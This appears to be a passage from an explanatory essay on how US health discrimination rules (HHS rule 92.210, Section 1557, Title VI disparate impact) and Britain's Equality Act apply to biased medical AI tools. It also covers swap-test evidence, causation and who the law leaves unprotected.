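The rule binds organizations that receive money from HHS, such as hospitals, doctors' practices and insurers. This includes any provider who receives Medicare payments, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The rule doesn't cover a developer that gets no such money, so it doesn't protect a patient who uses that developer's chatbot at home. But a hospital is still responsible for what its contractors do, and can't avoid its duties by blaming the vendor of a biased system.

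HHS explained what it meant by reasonable efforts in a letter to health organizations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). HHS expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. Its suggestions include reading published research, asking vendors which inputs a tool uses, and testing whether the output varies with race, sex or age. The last of these is a swap test, although HHS doesn't require one. A hospital can reduce the risk of discrimination by training staff to override the tool, auditing its results or stopping its use.

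The letter applies these duties to the old kidney formula. A hospital that still uses it must try to ensure that a patient entered as Black gets any referral or place on the transplant list that the same patient would have got if entered as "non-Black". HHS did not ask whether the race term made the estimates more accurate, which is what matters under the fairness standard. It did accept that age is more likely than race to have a sound clinical purpose, so a tool that uses age may need less correction.

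The duty to identify tools covers only those with inputs that "measure" a protected attribute. The algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost used age and sex but not race, so a hospital could have identified it and still not checked it for racial bias. It is also unclear how the wording applies to a language model, which has no fixed inputs and reads whatever the doctor pastes in. HHS seems to have understood the duty broadly in 2025, since its letter also discusses pulse oximeters, finger clips that can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin even though nobody enters the patient's race.

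In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the provisions of the regulation that treated discrimination by gender identity as sex discrimination. The rest of the regulation, including 92.210, remains in force, as HHS explained in the Federal Register (2026), but HHS will no longer act on the voided provisions. Transgender patients have lost this protection, and some of the largest effects in swap tests of language models concerned their mental health referrals.

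### Treatment and impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is a decision made because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group without adequate justification.

Suppose testing shows that a hospital's system keeps the white chest-pain patient for a second troponin test and sends the Black patient home because of the word "Black". This looks like disparate treatment, but a disparate-treatment claim generally requires intent, and nobody at the hospital decided to give Black patients worse care. Intent is easier to show for the kidney formula, because its developers chose to include race and a laboratory knowingly applied the multiplier.

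A hospital that has seen the test results and still uses the system has a weaker defense. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will disadvantage women is not enough to show intent. Lawmakers must have chosen the policy at least partly because of that effect. But the policy in that case, a hiring preference for veterans, did not mention sex. A system that responds to the word "Black" is not neutral in the same way, so the hospital might not be able to rely on the decision.

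The cost algorithm is a better example of disparate impact. In a typical case, the claimant first shows that a rule burdens a group. The organization must then show that it needs the rule, and the claimant can reply that an alternative would serve the same purpose with less harm. The algorithm ranked Black patients below equally ill white patients, and its developer could have reduced the error by predicting illness instead of cost. These facts would support a strong claim wherever the law recognizes disparate impact.

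### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal policy now opposes disparate impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using disparate impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect.

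LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* describes the provisions HHS removed, including one that prohibited running a program in ways that had a discriminatory effect. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so they depended on federal agencies to act. Without these provisions, Title VI offers them no practical remedy for disparate impact.

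HHS argues that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organizations to balance their results by race to avoid investigation. Statistical disparities can still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, an opinion piece about the earlier Justice Department rule, argues that the rule misrepresents the law. Either way, the cost algorithm shows that organizations can sometimes reduce a disparity without balancing their results by race.

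The July change's effect on Section 1557 is uncertain. LeadingAge notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But the Section 1557 regulation's specific prohibitions on race discrimination come from the Title VI regulation, which no longer includes the effects test. A patient could argue that Section 1557 also has a general prohibition, which the borrowed provisions do not limit.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether Section 1557 allows disparate impact claims. CHLPI (2025) describes *CVS v. Doe*, in which patients with HIV objected to an insurance plan that made them get their drugs by mail. They said this took away their contact with a pharmacist and threatened their privacy. The Court dismissed the case without deciding the question.

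Rule 92.210 therefore remains in force, but HHS may now apply it more narrowly to race. A hospital that ignored its pulse oximeters' errors could argue that it never intended to treat anyone differently. HHS still enforces Section 1557 in other cases. In September, HHS (2026) found that Duke's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions.

The new policy could also threaten measures that the fairness standard permits. Besides the effects test, HHS removed a provision that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. The extra waiting time credited to Black kidney transplant candidates corrects a known distortion in their records, but eligibility depends on recorded race. An opponent could call that disparate treatment, and defenders of the measure can no longer cite the removed provision.

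### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 makes a similar distinction but doesn't require intent. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, disability or sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination means applying to everyone a rule that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act has applied to most services, including medical care, since October 2010, and its ban on age discrimination against adults in those services took effect in October 2012.

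A good motive is no defense to direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), decided under an earlier law, a council let people of state pension age swim free. The age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because he would have swum free if he had been a woman. A swap test makes the same kind of comparison. If a British hospital's system sent the chest-pain patient home because he was recorded as "Black", the hospital could not defend itself by saying that nobody had intended to discriminate.

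Direct race discrimination generally can't be justified, even by accurate statistics. British immigration officers at Prague airport questioned Roma travelers more closely because Roma were more likely to claim asylum. In 2004 the House of Lords ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, although the generalization was true. The fairness standard is more permissive, since it allows a system to use a group difference that improves a medical decision.

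Britain's older carbamazepine advice shows how the two can conflict. It recommended a gene test for patients of Han Chinese origin, who are more likely than Europeans to have a severe skin reaction to the drug. A European patient who was not offered the test and then had a reaction might claim direct discrimination. The hospital could reply that the Act compares only people whose circumstances are materially alike, and that Han Chinese and European patients' risks differed greatly. But the hospital would have inferred that difference from ethnicity, much as the officers did in Prague. The 2026 guideline avoids the problem by recommending the test for everyone.

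Age is an exception because the Act allows direct age discrimination if it is proportionate. A hospital can therefore defend ordering a coronary scan for the 75-year-old and not for the 25-year-old.

Indirect discrimination covers the system that kept everyone with "pressing" pain and missed more heart attacks among patients who needed interpreters. Most of those patients would have foreign national origins, which the Act includes under race. The hospital would have to justify the rule, which would be difficult if it had enough beds to keep patients with burning pain as well. The patients would not need to explain why the rule put them at a disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than other candidates, for unknown reasons. The Supreme Court held that they did not have to establish the reason, which helps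 anyone challenging an AI system whose workings are unclear.

### Patients the law leaves out

Neither Section 1557 nor the Equality Act protects income or housing status. If a system offers the richer 55-year-old a coronary scan and the poorer one only reassurance, the poorer patient may have a claim for negligent care but has none for income discrimination. The same is true of a homeless patient whom a language model needlessly refers for a mental health assessment.

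Poor patients sometimes have an indirect legal route. If poverty is more common in an ethnic group, a rule that disadvantages poor patients also disadvantages that group, and British law would require the hospital to justify it. In the United States, HHS has closed the equivalent route under Title VI. A poor white patient in a mostly white town might have no such claim in either country, although the system treated him just as unfairly. Scotland and Wales also require some public bodies to consider poverty when they make strategic decisions, but this gives individual patients no right to sue.

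*Arbitrariness as Discrimination* (Pinto, 2021) explains that most legal systems limit discrimination law to listed traits. Pinto thinks the law should also cover arbitrary distinctions, which are those that have nothing to do with the purpose of the good being distributed and that nothing else justifies. In her view, these include decisions that rely on an unreliable proxy, such as a lawyer's recommendation to hire the interns who stay latest at the office, whatever the quality of their work. She argues that such decisions are wrong because they ignore people's own abilities and needs.

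Her view would give a claim to the poorer patient, and also to the patient whom a system refused a scan because he was born in March. She still considers distinctions that demean disadvantaged groups the worst kind. Lists have a practical advantage, because a hospital can test its system for six attributes but not for every detail in a patient's record. That is a good reason to limit what hospitals must test, but a weaker one for denying a claim to someone who can show that an unlisted detail changed his care.

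### From a swap test to a legal claim

Someone who sues has to show what happened to her, but a swap test usually involves invented patients. She may not know that the hospital used AI. HHS suggests telling patients about tools that pose a risk of discrimination, but doesn't require it. Even if she knows, the doctor may have made the decision without following the system's advice.

Proving causation can also be hard when a system's answers vary. Suppose that among patients with the same record, it sends home 15% of those labeled Black and 10% of those labeled white. Of every 100 Black patients, 15 go home, but 10 of them would have gone home anyway if the label never makes the system keep someone it would otherwise have sent away. The chance that race made the difference for any one of the 15 is therefore

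(15 − 10) / 15 = 33%

A court that asked whether race more likely than not made the difference would reject each patient's claim, even if a large swap test proved that the system responds to race. If the rates were 40% and 10%, the chance that race made the difference would be 75%, and each claim could succeed. British courts instead ask whether race had a significant influence on the treatment. If a claimant presents enough evidence to suggest discrimination, which could include a swap test, the hospital has to prove that it did not discriminate.

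The patient may also need to show harm. In the earlier example, sending patients home without a second test led to 30 extra missed heart attacks per 10,000 patients, so nearly all of them suffered no physical injury. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that patients can't recover damages for emotional distress under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. A physical therapy clinic had refused to provide a sign language interpreter for a deaf and legally blind woman. The Equality Act, by contrast, allows compensation for injured feelings.

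An American patient who can't prove a financial or physical loss can still complain to HHS, which can investigate and seek changes without awarding her damages. If the system's answer depended on her race, a swap test would be useful evidence in that investigation too, but HHS could act under Title VI only if it treated this as intentional discrimination.
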